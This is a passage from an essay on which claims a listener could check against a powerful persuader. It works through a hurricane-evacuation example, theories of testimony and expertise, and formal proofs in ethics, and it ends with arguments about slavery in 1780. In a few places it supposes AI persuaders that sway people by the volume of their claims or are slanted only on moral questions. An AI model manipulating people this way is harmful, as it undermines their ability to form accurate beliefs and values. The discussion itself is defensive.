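| The order to leave carries the county's digital signature | Proof | A program can check it against the county's public key |
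| The storm's center will pass close to her town | Forecasting record | Forecasters have predicted many storms' paths |
| Its winds will exceed 110 miles an hour | Forecasting record | The same, but the record is weaker |
| Another storm will probably form within a week | Forecasting record | Forecasters publish probabilities for this |
| Her floor is 9 feet above sea level | Demonstration | Two surveyors can measure it separately |
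| Her car can go 150 miles on one tank | Demonstration | She can drive it |
| Two feet of fast water can carry off a car | Demonstration | Engineers can repeat the test |
| A generator running indoors fills a house with carbon monoxide | Demonstration | A cheap meter detects it |
| This storm would raise the sea 12 feet at her street | Indirectly | It comes from a computer model, and few storms have hit her street |
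| A hurricane flooded the street in 1961 | Indirectly | Only photographs and memories remain |
| The sea wall will hold | Indirectly | Inspectors can only judge it, short of testing it to destruction |
| Her brother will take her in, as he promised | Indirectly | She knows how he has behaved before |
| The road will be open tomorrow | Not in time | It depends on accidents and other drivers |
| Officials want her safe and aren't just avoiding blame | Not in time | They would give the same order either way |
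| Nobody will rob the house while she is away | Not in time | It depends on strangers' plans |
| Her father, who has a weak heart, will be safer on the road than at home | Not in time | He can't do both |

Ten of the eighteen practical beliefs could pass a strict test, including a resident's belief about how hard a hurricane's wind will blow. Her belief about how deep the water will be could not, though it may matter most, since water has killed far more people in American hurricanes than wind has. That belief could pass too if somebody published a scored record of flood forecasts for streets like hers.

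The forecasts of the storm's path have an unusually good record. The National Hurricane Center, the American government's forecaster, issues a new forecast every six hours and later compares it with the path the storm took. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, scored 240 Atlantic forecasts from 2025. The average error was about 23 miles at 12 hours, 61 miles at two days and 186 miles at five days. They also compared the forecasts with a simple model that knows only how past storms moved and how this one is moving:

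*skill = 100 × (simple model's error − forecaster's error) ÷ simple model's error*

Two-day forecasts had 72 percent less error than the simple model, so the simple model must have missed by about 220 miles. Wind speed was harder to predict. The average two-day error was about 16 miles an hour, roughly the width of Category 2 on the five-step hurricane scale.

The National Hurricane Center judges its own forecasts, since it also determines afterward where each storm went. Satellites and other forecasters follow the same storms, which makes this less of a concern. Anyone can also download individual errors going back to 1970 from the center's *Forecast Verification* page. The listener should look at those as well as the average, which hides a few very large misses. A single accurate forecast is weaker evidence. According to ECO Magazine's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season to End with Seasonal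 Activity Predicted Ranges*, the path forecast four days before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica was only about 13 miles off, but Cangialosi and colleagues report much larger errors for two other storms that year, Imelda and Fernand.

The listener also has little time. The center issues a hurricane warning about 36 hours before dangerous winds arrive. If the road takes 15 hours to clear, she has at most 21 hours to finish her checks. She could have done some of them in the spring, such as measuring the height of her floor and testing her car.

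### Beliefs that rarely pass

Few historical claims would pass the rule, because nobody can rerun the past. A historian can sometimes forecast what an unopened archive will contain, but most disputes about the past are about how to interpret documents that both sides have already seen.

Claims about single future events are easier to check, provided the events belong to a class with a known frequency, but choosing the class is difficult. The listener's father is a man over 80, a heart patient and a passenger in a comfortable car, and each description may suggest a different risk. A persuader can quote an accurate figure for whichever class suits him.

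Warnings of a catastrophe that has never happened can't be checked against a class of similar past cases. Suppose a pessimist gives the catastrophe a 2 percent chance each year and an optimist gives it 0.1 percent. The chance of twenty years without one is 67 percent if the pessimist is right and 98 percent if the optimist is. Twenty such years should therefore reduce the odds in the pessimist's favor by only about a third, and stronger evidence may not come until the catastrophe happens.

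A warning of an unprecedented catastrophe can still pass if the catastrophe would result from a familiar process. No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, but astronomers have predicted the paths of asteroids many thousands of times, so a forecast that one will hit a city could be based on a method with an excellent record. A warning about a new technology usually has no comparable record to support it. The listener can ask for demonstrations of the separate steps, but someone still has to judge whether those steps would occur together.

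Other people's intentions are hard to check because people can hide them or change them after the check. For example, a woman may believe that her brother would house her and her father for a month. His past kindness is good evidence for this, but he has never had to do it.

Causal claims can fail this test even when the evidence for them is overwhelming. Nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for 30 years, so the case that smoking causes lung cancer rested on other evidence. In the 1950s, the statistician Ronald Fisher, also a consultant to the tobacco industry, suggested that an inherited trait might cause both smoking and cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 with a short proof. If smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers, and the trait explained all of the difference, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody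 knew of such a trait. Someone who accepted only checkable claims could accept the proof, but not the judgment that no such trait exists. A smoker who insisted on an experiment would have kept smoking, and tobacco companies encouraged people to wait for more proof.

### How much could anyone check?

Philosophers call what people learn from others testimony, and they have argued since the eighteenth century about what justifies believing it. David Hume wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert, *Testimony*, 2018). He thought people are entitled to trust testimony because they have found by experience that it is usually right. A forecasting record applies the same idea more strictly, since somebody writes down every claim and counts the errors.

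The philosopher C. A. J. Coady replied that nobody has enough experience of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out two of his objections. First, a listener may have to ask Bill whether Alice is reliable, then ask Carly about Bill, and so either go around in a circle or never stop. Second, she would have to confirm a great many facts of history, medicine and biology for herself, and nobody has the time. Myles Burnyeat wrote in *How do I know?*, in the London Review of Books, that Coady had demonstrated "that I know nothing on my own".

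Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, proposed an alternative. He thought people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, with some sense of whom not to trust. They can therefore reasonably believe a speaker unless they have a reason not to, much as they can believe their eyes. Critics object that this permits gullibility. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, that describes tigers eating their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt it, but it would be silly to believe it. A skilled persuader would also avoid giving listeners a reason to doubt.

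An intermediate position requires evidence that the speaker is reliable on the subject in question. A woman can believe a friend who says he has a new puppy because all his earlier claims of this kind were true. The usual objections are that small children have no such evidence about their parents, and that a traveler seems justified in believing a stranger's directions to her hotel, though she can at least check the directions by following them.

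Coady seems right that nobody could build all their knowledge from checks. A gate doesn't require this, because it applies only to changes in belief after the listener adopts it. She keeps everything she has already learned from parents, teachers and books, including what she knows about proof checkers and satellites. She also keeps any false beliefs she already had, and may need a certificate to drop each one.

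Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that even scientists can't check most of what they rely on. He describes a physics paper with 99 authors that measured how often a certain kind of particle appeared. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups then searched more than two million photographs to find 47 relevant events. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how the others had reached a given number in the paper. None could have done the work alone, and the result would have been obsolete long before one person could finish. Hardwig concludes that someone who insisted on independence in everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts.

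This is a strong argument against requiring each person to check every claim herself. A community can share the work, as the physicists did. But Hardwig also allows a layperson to refuse to defer when an expert is lying or has an interest in the outcome, and both may be true of a persuader. The layperson still needs a way to decide which experts to trust.

### Testing experts on eclipses

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers five kinds of evidence a layperson could use to choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests, and their past successes. A persuader can easily exploit the first kind, arguments. Goldman suggests that the expert who always has a rebuttal probably knows more, but warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

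Agreement helps only if the people who agree would have noticed an error. Suppose one expert has endorsed a claim and a colleague then endorses it too. The listener should multiply her odds by:

*chance the colleague agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance the colleague agrees if it is false*

A guru's devoted follower agrees with him whether or not a claim is true, so even a thousand such followers agreeing doesn't change the odds that it is true. The same holds for a colleague who agrees with an expert 80 percent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. If a critic would agree with 90 percent of the expert's true claims and 30 percent of his false ones, the critic's agreement triples the odds that a claim is true.

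Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with only 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. However, a whole field can share a bias, and then its members' agreement and credentials will reflect it too.

Goldman thinks past successes may be the best evidence of expertise. A layperson can judge some of them, because some claims that only an expert can assess today will be obvious to everyone later. In his example, only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there can look up on the day and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't. The same test works for mechanics and doctors when a layperson can see that a repair or treatment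 has worked. Experts who pass can then vouch for their students and colleagues.

Goldman admits that people can rarely get these records. A juror, for example, can't investigate the expert witnesses. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) goes further and argues that philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice/expert problem. Even a good record covers only the predictions in it, and experts in many fields make few predictions that a layperson could ever confirm.

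A persuader can also use predictions that someone else worked out. In 1504, Christopher Columbus was stranded in Jamaica, and the islanders had grown tired of feeding his crew. He knew from an almanac that a lunar eclipse was coming, so he told them that God was angry and would darken the moon. The eclipse came on time, and the islanders brought food. The correct prediction was evidence that the almanac's compiler understood the moon's movements, but not that God was angry.

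### Practices that nobody can explain

Some valuable knowledge does not come from experts. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that can cause cyanide poisoning. Women scrape, grate and wash it, separate the liquid from the solids, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day. Boiling alone removes the bitterness and prevents immediate illness, but the remaining poison causes harm over years, which hardly anyone there has seen because the full method prevents it.

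Suppose a visitor tells a Tukanoan mother that boiling is enough to make the root safe. He can show her that the boiled root isn't bitter and that nobody who eats it falls ill that week, and her neighbors can repeat the demonstration. If she takes this as evidence of safety, the root will slowly poison her family. The rule protects her only if she makes him state what "safe" means, because a week's demonstration can't show that people who eat the root will stay healthy for twenty years. Until he can show that, she keeps her old method, though she has no such proof for it either.

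The rule thus favors whatever people already do. This is good for the Tukanoans but bad for newcomers, who would reject the same method of preparing manioc as unproven. When the Portuguese took manioc to Africa, they didn't take such methods with it, and cyanide poisoning from manioc still occurs there. A tradition's age is only weak evidence in its favor, since doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years.

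A misleading demonstration can also lead people to abandon a good practice. The British navy prevented scurvy with lemon juice, then switched to lime juice, which contained much less vitamin C and lost most of it in processing. Shorter voyages on faster ships hid the problem until 1875, when men on an Arctic expedition got scurvy despite carrying plenty of juice. After more such failures, many experts concluded that citrus didn't prevent scurvy, and it took decades to correct the mistake.

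### If experts stop changing their minds

Alexander ignores clever arguments about ancient history because he knows little about it. Experts usually have less reason to ignore arguments in their own fields, since good arguments convince them much more often than bad ones do. This lets them adopt strange new ideas before anyone can prove or demonstrate them. They would lose that ability if a persuader could convince them of anything.

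In the earlier betting example, the listener could infer much less from being convinced once half of all arguments came from the persuader. An expert in the same position may decide not to pursue a promising new idea, and then nobody will gather the evidence it needs for a certificate.

An AI system doesn't need superior knowledge to be this persuasive. The systems in the British experiments gained much of their advantage from the volume of their claims. Such a system may still turn out to know more than human experts, in which case their judgment would hardly matter. The damage from accepting only checkable claims would vary by field. Mathematicians could ask for formal proofs and keep working, while historians would lose much of what they do.

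Experts can limit the damage by treating an argument as a reason to investigate rather than to believe. A laboratory could set aside a tenth of its budget for ideas that sound good but haven't passed a test, though a persuader could still influence how it spends that tenth.

### Acting on claims that haven't passed

The woman on the coast can also act without accepting the warning. Suppose leaving for two nights costs her $400, and being at home during a flood would be as bad for her as losing $100,000. Leaving is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 0.4 percent, so she doesn't have to believe that one is coming.

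Such a low threshold is easy to exploit. A burglar who wants the street empty only has to make a flood seem slightly possible, and ten false alarms would cost a resident $4,000. She can protect herself by deciding beforehand how to respond to an unchecked warning, such as by filling the tank and packing, and by setting a yearly limit on what she spends on these warnings. But someone who wants her to stay could use up the limit with false alarms before the real storm, so warnings that pass a check should not count toward it.

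Insurance lets her prepare for a flood without deciding how likely it is. Some policies pay a fixed sum whenever the wind at a named weather station passes a stated speed, so nobody has to agree on what damaged the house. But a persuader can frighten her into buying a policy she doesn't need, or sell her one that excludes the damage she is most likely to suffer. She also has to buy early, since federal flood insurance usually takes 30 days to take effect. Insurance can't replace her father, and a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt the insurer.

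Most people would also want to exempt their family, friends and doctor from the rule. Ordinary life would be nearly impossible otherwise, and a long record of honesty is good evidence even if nobody has scored it. But a persuader can then try to convince the listener's sister instead, or imitate the sister's voice on the telephone. If the listener exempts 20 people, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of passing on one of the persuader's false claims in a given year, the chance that at least one will is about 64 percent.

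The listener can reduce this risk by calling people back on a number she already has, and by exempting from the rule only what they have seen for themselves. She should believe her sister's report that water is coming over the road outside the sister's house. But if her sister says she has heard that the sea wall will fail, the listener should ask who told her.

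## Which moral beliefs could pass

The woman on the coast has a neighbor without a car. She can measure whether he and his dog would fit in hers, but she can't use a proof, forecasting record or demonstration to check whether she ought to take him. Most moral beliefs can't be checked in these ways either. If she applies her rule to moral claims, she will mostly keep the moral views she had when she adopted it. If she doesn't, a persuader can try to change her values without challenging her factual beliefs.

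### The verification principle

The logical positivists, a group of philosophers based mainly in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, proposed a similar rule for language. A. J. Ayer gave the best-known English version in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). His verification principle counts a statement as meaningful only if it is true or false by definition, as in mathematics, or if some possible observation would bear on its truth. "Stealing is wrong" seems to meet neither condition. Ayer concluded that it has no factual content and only expresses disapproval. He thought people who seem to be arguing about right and wrong are really arguing about the facts of the case.

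A gate that accepts only checkable claims divides them in much the same way, with proofs for what follows by logic and forecasts and demonstrations for what people can observe. But it is a more modest standard, because it doesn't treat unchecked claims as meaningless. "Slavery is wrong" can be meaningful and true even if nobody can check it by any of these methods.

Critics asked whether Ayer's principle passes its own test. It isn't a truth of logic, and no observation would bear on it, so it seems meaningless by its own standard. Ayer answered in 1946 that he meant it as a definition, and Rudolf Carnap treated such principles as proposals about how to use language. People can reject a proposal even though they can't refute it, so the conclusion that ethics has no factual content matters only to those who have agreed to use words in Ayer's way.

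This reply works better for a gate, because a listener who ignores unchecked arguments isn't claiming that they are all worthless, just as someone who locks her door at night isn't claiming that everyone outside is a burglar. If a persuader objects that the listener's rule fails its own test, he hasn't shown that the rule contradicts itself, and she can ignore his objection as another unchecked argument.

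Someone who adopts this rule presumably thinks it will leave her better off. Part of that belief is factual, and researchers could test it by having a persuader lobby two groups about the same 200 factual questions while only one group used the rule. The rest is a value judgment about how many true beliefs she would give up to avoid a false one. She made that judgment before she adopted the rule, and afterward no argument can get her to revise it. She should therefore set a date in advance for reconsidering the rule, though a persuader will save his best arguments for that day.

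The first version of Ayer's principle also failed to exclude any statement, as Ayer later admitted. It counted a statement as checkable if it yielded a new observable prediction when combined with other premises. For example, the nonsensical claim "the Absolute is lazy" can be combined with the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this paper is white." Together they imply that this paper is white, which anyone can check.

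A persuader could try to support a moral claim by tying it to a forecast. He might say that if his cause is just, the harvest will be good, then correctly forecast a good harvest. His forecast is evidence that he knows about harvests, but the premise linking harvests to justice never passed a check.

### What a proof can establish in ethics

In ethics too, a proof supports its conclusion only if the premises are true, but it can still be valuable. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about systems that combine people's rankings of several options into one ranking for the group. Nipkow (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, checked two proofs of it in Isabelle. The theorem concerns two conditions:

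- Unanimity: if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- Independence: how the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, the only systems that meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which the same person always gets her way.

Unanimity is hard to dispute, so the main moral question is whether to accept independence. Suppose five people rank a library, a park and a road, with two points for each first place and one for each second.

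| | Three people's ranking | Two people's ranking | Library | Park | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vote | Library, park, road | Park, road, library | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Second vote | Library, park, road | Park, library, road | 8 | 7 | 0 |

The park wins the first vote and the library wins the second, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. The points system therefore violates independence. One can see this as a flaw, since the two park supporters might put the library last just to hurt its chances, but they might also do so because they would really hate it. Nipkow's first version represents each person's preferences as numbers, but under independence, the group can use only the order of those numbers. Whether strong feelings should count for more than weak ones is a moral question that the proof can't settle.

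The formal version did improve the mathematics. A page and a half of published proof became about six pages, and Nipkow had to supply missing cases in another published proof. He also found that the number of options doesn't have to be finite, though many accounts assume it does. This would be useful to a listener who wants to know exactly what she is committing herself to.

A theorem like Arrow's can also force her to change her moral beliefs. Suppose she is 90 percent sure of each of four claims: a voting system should produce a ranking whatever people prefer, it should respect unanimity, it should respect independence, and it should have no dictator. They can't all be true, so the chances that each is false must add up to at least 100 percent, and her average confidence in the four can't be higher than 75 percent. The proof doesn't show which one to doubt, so a persuader could try to influence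 that choice. He might also misstate the theorem by telling her that mathematicians have proved democracy impossible.

### Gewirth's argument in Isabelle

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to do without moral premises altogether. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* traces the argument to his 1978 book *Reason and Morality*. In outline, any agent has to reason as follows:

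1. I act for some purpose that I have freely chosen.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which others must respect.
6. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

Gewirth called the conclusion the principle of generic consistency. He thought that an agent who denied it would contradict himself.

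Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, verified the argument in Isabelle, a proof assistant. At first they proved only that each agent must claim the right for himself. In 2019 they added a proof that each agent must also grant it to every other agent. They explain in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) that they want to show that a computer can represent and check an ambitious ethical argument, not to defend Gewirth's theory.

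The Isabelle file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, contains nine axioms besides those of the underlying logic. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to supply some of these themselves to make the argument valid. One says that being an agent is an essential property of whoever has it. Another says that if something ought to be so, then it ought to be possible. The most important of the added axioms is, in slightly simplified notation:

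*◇φ → O(φ | □ Good(a, φ))*

Here φ is any state of affairs and *a* is any agent. Under the axiom, φ ought to be the case (O) if it is possible (◇) and is good for *a* by definition (□). The agent appears only in the condition, not in the conclusion, so something that is good *for her* ought to be the case without qualification, and this puts other people under a duty.

The argument's moral content comes from this axiom. Without it, step 4 establishes only that every agent needs freedom and wants to keep it. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in 1981 that needing something doesn't give anyone a right to it. Gewirth's defenders reply that an agent needs freedom for every purpose, so she can't coherently stop caring about it. That explains why she will always want others to leave her alone, but it doesn't show that they have a duty to do so.

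Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call the axiom the weakest implicit premise they could find so far, and someone may find a weaker one. They also used a program to find a small model in which all the axioms hold, which shows that the axioms don't contradict one another. A skeptic who once had to argue with a whole book can now dispute a single line, but she can still reject that line without contradicting herself.

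*Safety without alignment* (2023) suggests using Gewirth's principle to constrain advanced AI systems. If one accepts the argument for the principle, it binds any agent that can reason and act on purposes, whether human or machine. But an AI system that didn't accept the argument's axiom could reason perfectly and still have no reason to obey the principle. Its designers could build the axiom in, but they would then be relying on their own moral judgment rather than on a proof. The paper describes much of its proposal as a research plan.

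### Can a moral adviser have a record?

If nobody can prove the premises, an adviser's record of being right may not justify accepting them either. Goldman's astronomer can earn trust because everyone can see the predicted eclipse. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in papers of 2008 and 2011 that moral advisers can't earn it this way. To test one, a listener would have to know the right answers already, and she can reach them only through somebody's moral judgment. McGrath calls this kind of testing "calibration", a looser use of the word than in forecasting.

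One might reply that a listener can learn something by checking her advisers' answers against her own, even if some of hers are wrong. Suppose she is right about 80 percent of yes-or-no moral questions and scores her advisers by how often they agree with her. One adviser is a flatterer, and the others make their mistakes independently of hers.

| Adviser | Actually right | Agrees with her |
|---|---|---|
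| Perfect | 100% | 80% |
| Very good | 90% | 74% |
| Poor | 60% | 56% |
| Flatterer who copies her views | 80% | 100% |

Her scores put the independent advisers in the correct order, so McGrath's problem doesn't make testing useless. But the flatterer outscores them all, including the perfect one. She can guard against him by collecting the advisers' answers before they learn her opinions. An adviser who grew up with the same prejudices is harder to guard against, since he will agree with her mistakes without trying to. She also has no independent evidence that she is right 80 percent of the time. If she were right less than half the time, her scores would put the independent advisers in the reverse order.

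A listener could test an adviser's consistency. She could ask him to judge 100 disputes, then swap the names of the two sides and count how often his verdict changed. Anyone could repeat this test, which would expose favoritism but not terrible principles applied consistently.

She could also look for advisers who were ahead of their time. Around 1785, Jeremy Bentham argued in an essay, unpublished in his lifetime, that the law shouldn't punish sex between men. By the standards of many countries today, he was right. But today's standards may be mistaken too, and a persuader who could shape the next generation's opinions would look ahead of his time whatever he said. Scoring advisers on how well they forecast her own considered judgment has the same weakness.

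In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen defines a cognitive island as a field where only experts can recognize other experts, and which has no link to a field where outsiders can test people. Morality may be one, if it takes good moral judgment to recognize good moral judgment. Someone who starts with bad judgment may then choose bad advisers, who make her judgment worse, so she chooses even worse ones next time. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen to someone who is careful and sincere at every step.

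Nguyen thinks people on such an island still have some ways to find experts. For example, they can consult several people who formed their views independently and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This helps less against a persuader who can reach all of them. A more ambitious response would be to connect the island to a field where outsiders can test people, as some recent proposals for AI systems try to do.

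### Philosophy without a quick test

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai points out that a mathematician can end a dispute by producing a proof, whereas in philosophy perhaps no fixed number of rounds of argument is enough to settle one. He compares philosophy to a computer that may change its answer at any time. Even if it eventually settles on the right answer, an observer never knows whether it has done so yet.

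The lack of a quick test may make AI systems worse at philosophy than at other subjects. A company can reward a model thousands of times a day for proofs that a proof checker accepts, but it can't do the same for correct moral conclusions. One substitute would be to train a second model to judge arguments and then search for arguments it rates highly. Dai doubts this is safe. He thinks philosophers also need ways to come up with new ideas and to change how they judge ideas as they learn, and neither is easy to capture in training data.

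Dai later discussed with Forethought's Fin Moorhouse whether AI systems' wisdom will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, a listener could soon face systems that are excellent at arguing about morals but no better than she is at answering moral questions correctly.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson has a more encouraging view of his subject. He thinks philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and that it advances through many small contributions. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (April 2026) infers from this view that AI systems able to automate the sciences should also be able to automate philosophy, although its author thinks Dai is more likely to be right. A commenter on the post asks why, if philosophy is an ordinary science, people have formal theories of mathematical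 proof and scientific inference but nothing similar for philosophy. That is a good question, though philosophers and mathematicians took more than two thousand years to develop formal logic.

A reply to Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) argues that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, so good philosophy should prove itself in practice, for example by helping people build lasting institutions. A gate could accept that kind of evidence, but it would show competence more than goodness. For example, the Royal African Company, which shipped enslaved people across the Atlantic, lasted about eighty years.

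Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argues for optimism in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought. He gives about 60 percent odds that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. His main argument is that evolution selected people for reproduction and they still ended up knowing some philosophy, so developers who aim directly at philosophical skill should be able to do better. He rates current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates.

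He describes two plans. In the first, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the best of these systems grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people recognizing better philosophy than they can produce. In his interview with Forethought, Moorhouse doubted that this would work well enough. Small errors could add up. If each generation had a 5 percent chance of mistaking impressive reasoning for good reasoning, there would be about a 40 percent chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations, and later graders might inherit it.

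The second plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several AI systems to reason in different ways, such as by giving more or less weight to intuition. Developers would see which system did best on questions with checkable answers, then ask that system the moral questions. In Nguyen's terms, this would build a bridge to the island, because the system's record on checkable questions would be evidence of how well it answers moral ones.

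Shulman's plan suits a gate well because an ordinary forecasting record would serve as the certificate. The plan would probably eliminate systems that reason carelessly. But two systems could reason equally well about physics and elections while starting from different moral intuitions. No record on checkable questions could then show which system had the better intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this, but he thinks the plan gets about as close to the right answers as anyone can. A persuader could also build a system that was accurate about everything checkable and slanted only about morals.

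### The arguments against slavery in 1780

History provides a rough test of what a person would lose by accepting only moral claims that can be checked. In 1780, most educated people in Britain and its colonies accepted slavery or at least put up with it. Suppose one of them had decided that year to accept only claims that could be checked by proof, forecast or demonstration. Only some of the claims that opponents of slavery made, then or soon afterward, could have passed.

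| Claim | Could it have passed? |
|---|---|
| The slave trade kills a large share of the sailors who work in it | Yes, by counting names on ships' crew lists |
| On sugar estates, more enslaved people die than are born | Yes, from the estates' own records |
| Black people can write poetry and do astronomy | Yes, by demonstration |
| If all men are born free and equal, and Africans are men, then Africans are born free | Yes, by proof |
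| Free workers would produce sugar more cheaply | Testable, but it would probably have failed |
| An African's suffering matters as much as an Englishman's | No |
| Nobody may own another person | No |

Checkable claims helped the case against slavery. Traders said that slave ships trained sailors for the navy. In 1787, the campaigner Thomas Clarkson went through crew lists and found that about a fifth of the sailors died. Many people also defended slavery by saying that Africans were incapable of learning. Phillis Wheatley, who was enslaved in Boston, published a book of poems in 1773 with a statement from 18 prominent men that they believed she had written them. Someone who accepted only checkable claims would have considered this evidence and disregarded the traders' eloquence.

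But a slaveholder could accept such evidence and keep his slaves, or explain it away. In 1791, the free Black astronomer Benjamin Banneker sent Thomas Jefferson an almanac containing his own calculations, including predictions of eclipses that anyone could check. Jefferson thanked him, but years later suggested in a private letter that Banneker had had help.

A proof is even easier to escape, because a person can always give up a premise. The Massachusetts constitution of 1780 declared that all men are born free and equal. Elizabeth Freeman, an enslaved woman, won her freedom in court under it in 1781, and within two years the state's chief justice had told a jury that slavery was inconsistent with the constitution. Virginia's politicians had seen the same implication in 1776. They amended their own declaration so that men had equal rights only "when they enter into a state of society", which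 they took to exclude slaves. The amendment let them keep slavery without contradicting themselves.

The debate over slavery shows a danger in relying on checkable arguments. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that work done by slaves is the most expensive of all. He was probably wrong about Caribbean sugar estates, and Jamaica's sugar output fell sharply after emancipation in the 1830s. A listener whose case against slavery rested on costs would have had to drop it, even though slavery is just as wrong when it is profitable.

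If the rule had covered moral claims, a typical Englishman of 1780 would have kept the views on slavery he grew up with, because the most important claims against it could not have passed. Enslaved people didn't need an argument to know that slavery was wrong, but other people had to change their minds. Ships carried more than five million people out of Africa into slavery after 1780.

The same gate would also have blocked arguments for slavery. In the 1780s, many leading Virginians called slavery an evil while keeping slaves. By 1837, Senator John Calhoun of South Carolina was calling it "a positive good", and a generation of Southern writers had helped to make that view respectable. A Virginian who had adopted a gate in 1785 would at least have kept thinking slavery was evil. Moral argument has led to terrible mistakes as well as very important progress, and a gate would have stopped some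 of both.

### Fixed values, slow change or open argument

A listener who wants protection could hold her values fixed and demand checkable evidence only for factual claims. Her conduct could still improve a good deal. If she already objects to animal suffering, and repeated experiments suggest that crabs feel pain, she will change how she cooks them. Ayer would have expected facts to settle most of her moral disputes. But someone has to decide which claims are factual, and words like "cruel" and "exploited" both describe and condemn. If "this treatment is cruel" counts as a value judgment, she will never come to accept that a practice she grew up with is cruel.

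Fixing our values would make whatever is wrong with them permanent. Until now, bad values have usually had a chance to fade, because people die and their children disagree with them. A government or an AI system with fixed values might last much longer. Adelstein told Forethought that locking in current human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale. That depends on how wrong those values are, and our confidence in them doesn't settle the question, since people in 1780 were also confident in some values we now reject.

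A second option is to let moral views change slowly, through reflection without a persuader's help. The Quakers of Pennsylvania did something like this. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown protested against slavery, appealing to the Golden Rule. Eighty-eight years later, in 1776, the Quakers' Philadelphia meeting forbade its members to own slaves. The ban followed decades of visits by people like John Woolman, who talked to slaveholders one at a time, so the change also depended on persuasion, though from people who had nothing to gain by it.

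A listener could limit how quickly moral arguments change her mind, for example by letting them raise the odds of any claim by at most 10 percent a year. A view she gave a 5 percent chance would then take at least 31 years to reach 50 percent. In that time she could hear objections, talk to the people the view affected and see how others who had adopted it fared. But a patient persuader could still bring her to 50 percent in 31 years, so the limit helps only if something in those years would reveal a mistake.

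Slow reflection can go permanently wrong if the people reflecting leave someone out. Slaveholders reflecting only among themselves could have continued for centuries without hearing from a slave. A group that shuts out strangers to avoid manipulation, as in Christiano's proposal to shelter deliberation from competition, would also have to make sure it hadn't shut out its victims.

The remaining option is to keep listening and accept some manipulation for the sake of progress. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 70 percent chance that her present values are good enough. She should then open them to argument only if she would end up with good enough values more than 70 percent of the time. Argument among honest people of similar ability might meet that standard over a lifetime. But a persuader who could convince her of anything would give her whatever values he wanted her to have, so her chances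 would depend on his character and not on the merits of any argument. She also has to estimate both chances using the values she is unsure about.

A persuader could make a person's moral error permanent by convincing her to stop listening to anyone else. After other mistakes she can still hear objections, so she should be strictest about moral claims that would cut her off from critics or commit her to something she can't undo. She could act on less evidence when a change is easy to reverse, such as giving up meat for a year.

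Of the three options, changing moral beliefs slowly and accepting only factual claims that can be checked seems best for most people, because it protects them from sudden conversions without making their present mistakes permanent. But it would have been far too slow for the people on the slave ships. A listener considering which choices she can't undo should therefore count the harm that others will suffer while she waits.
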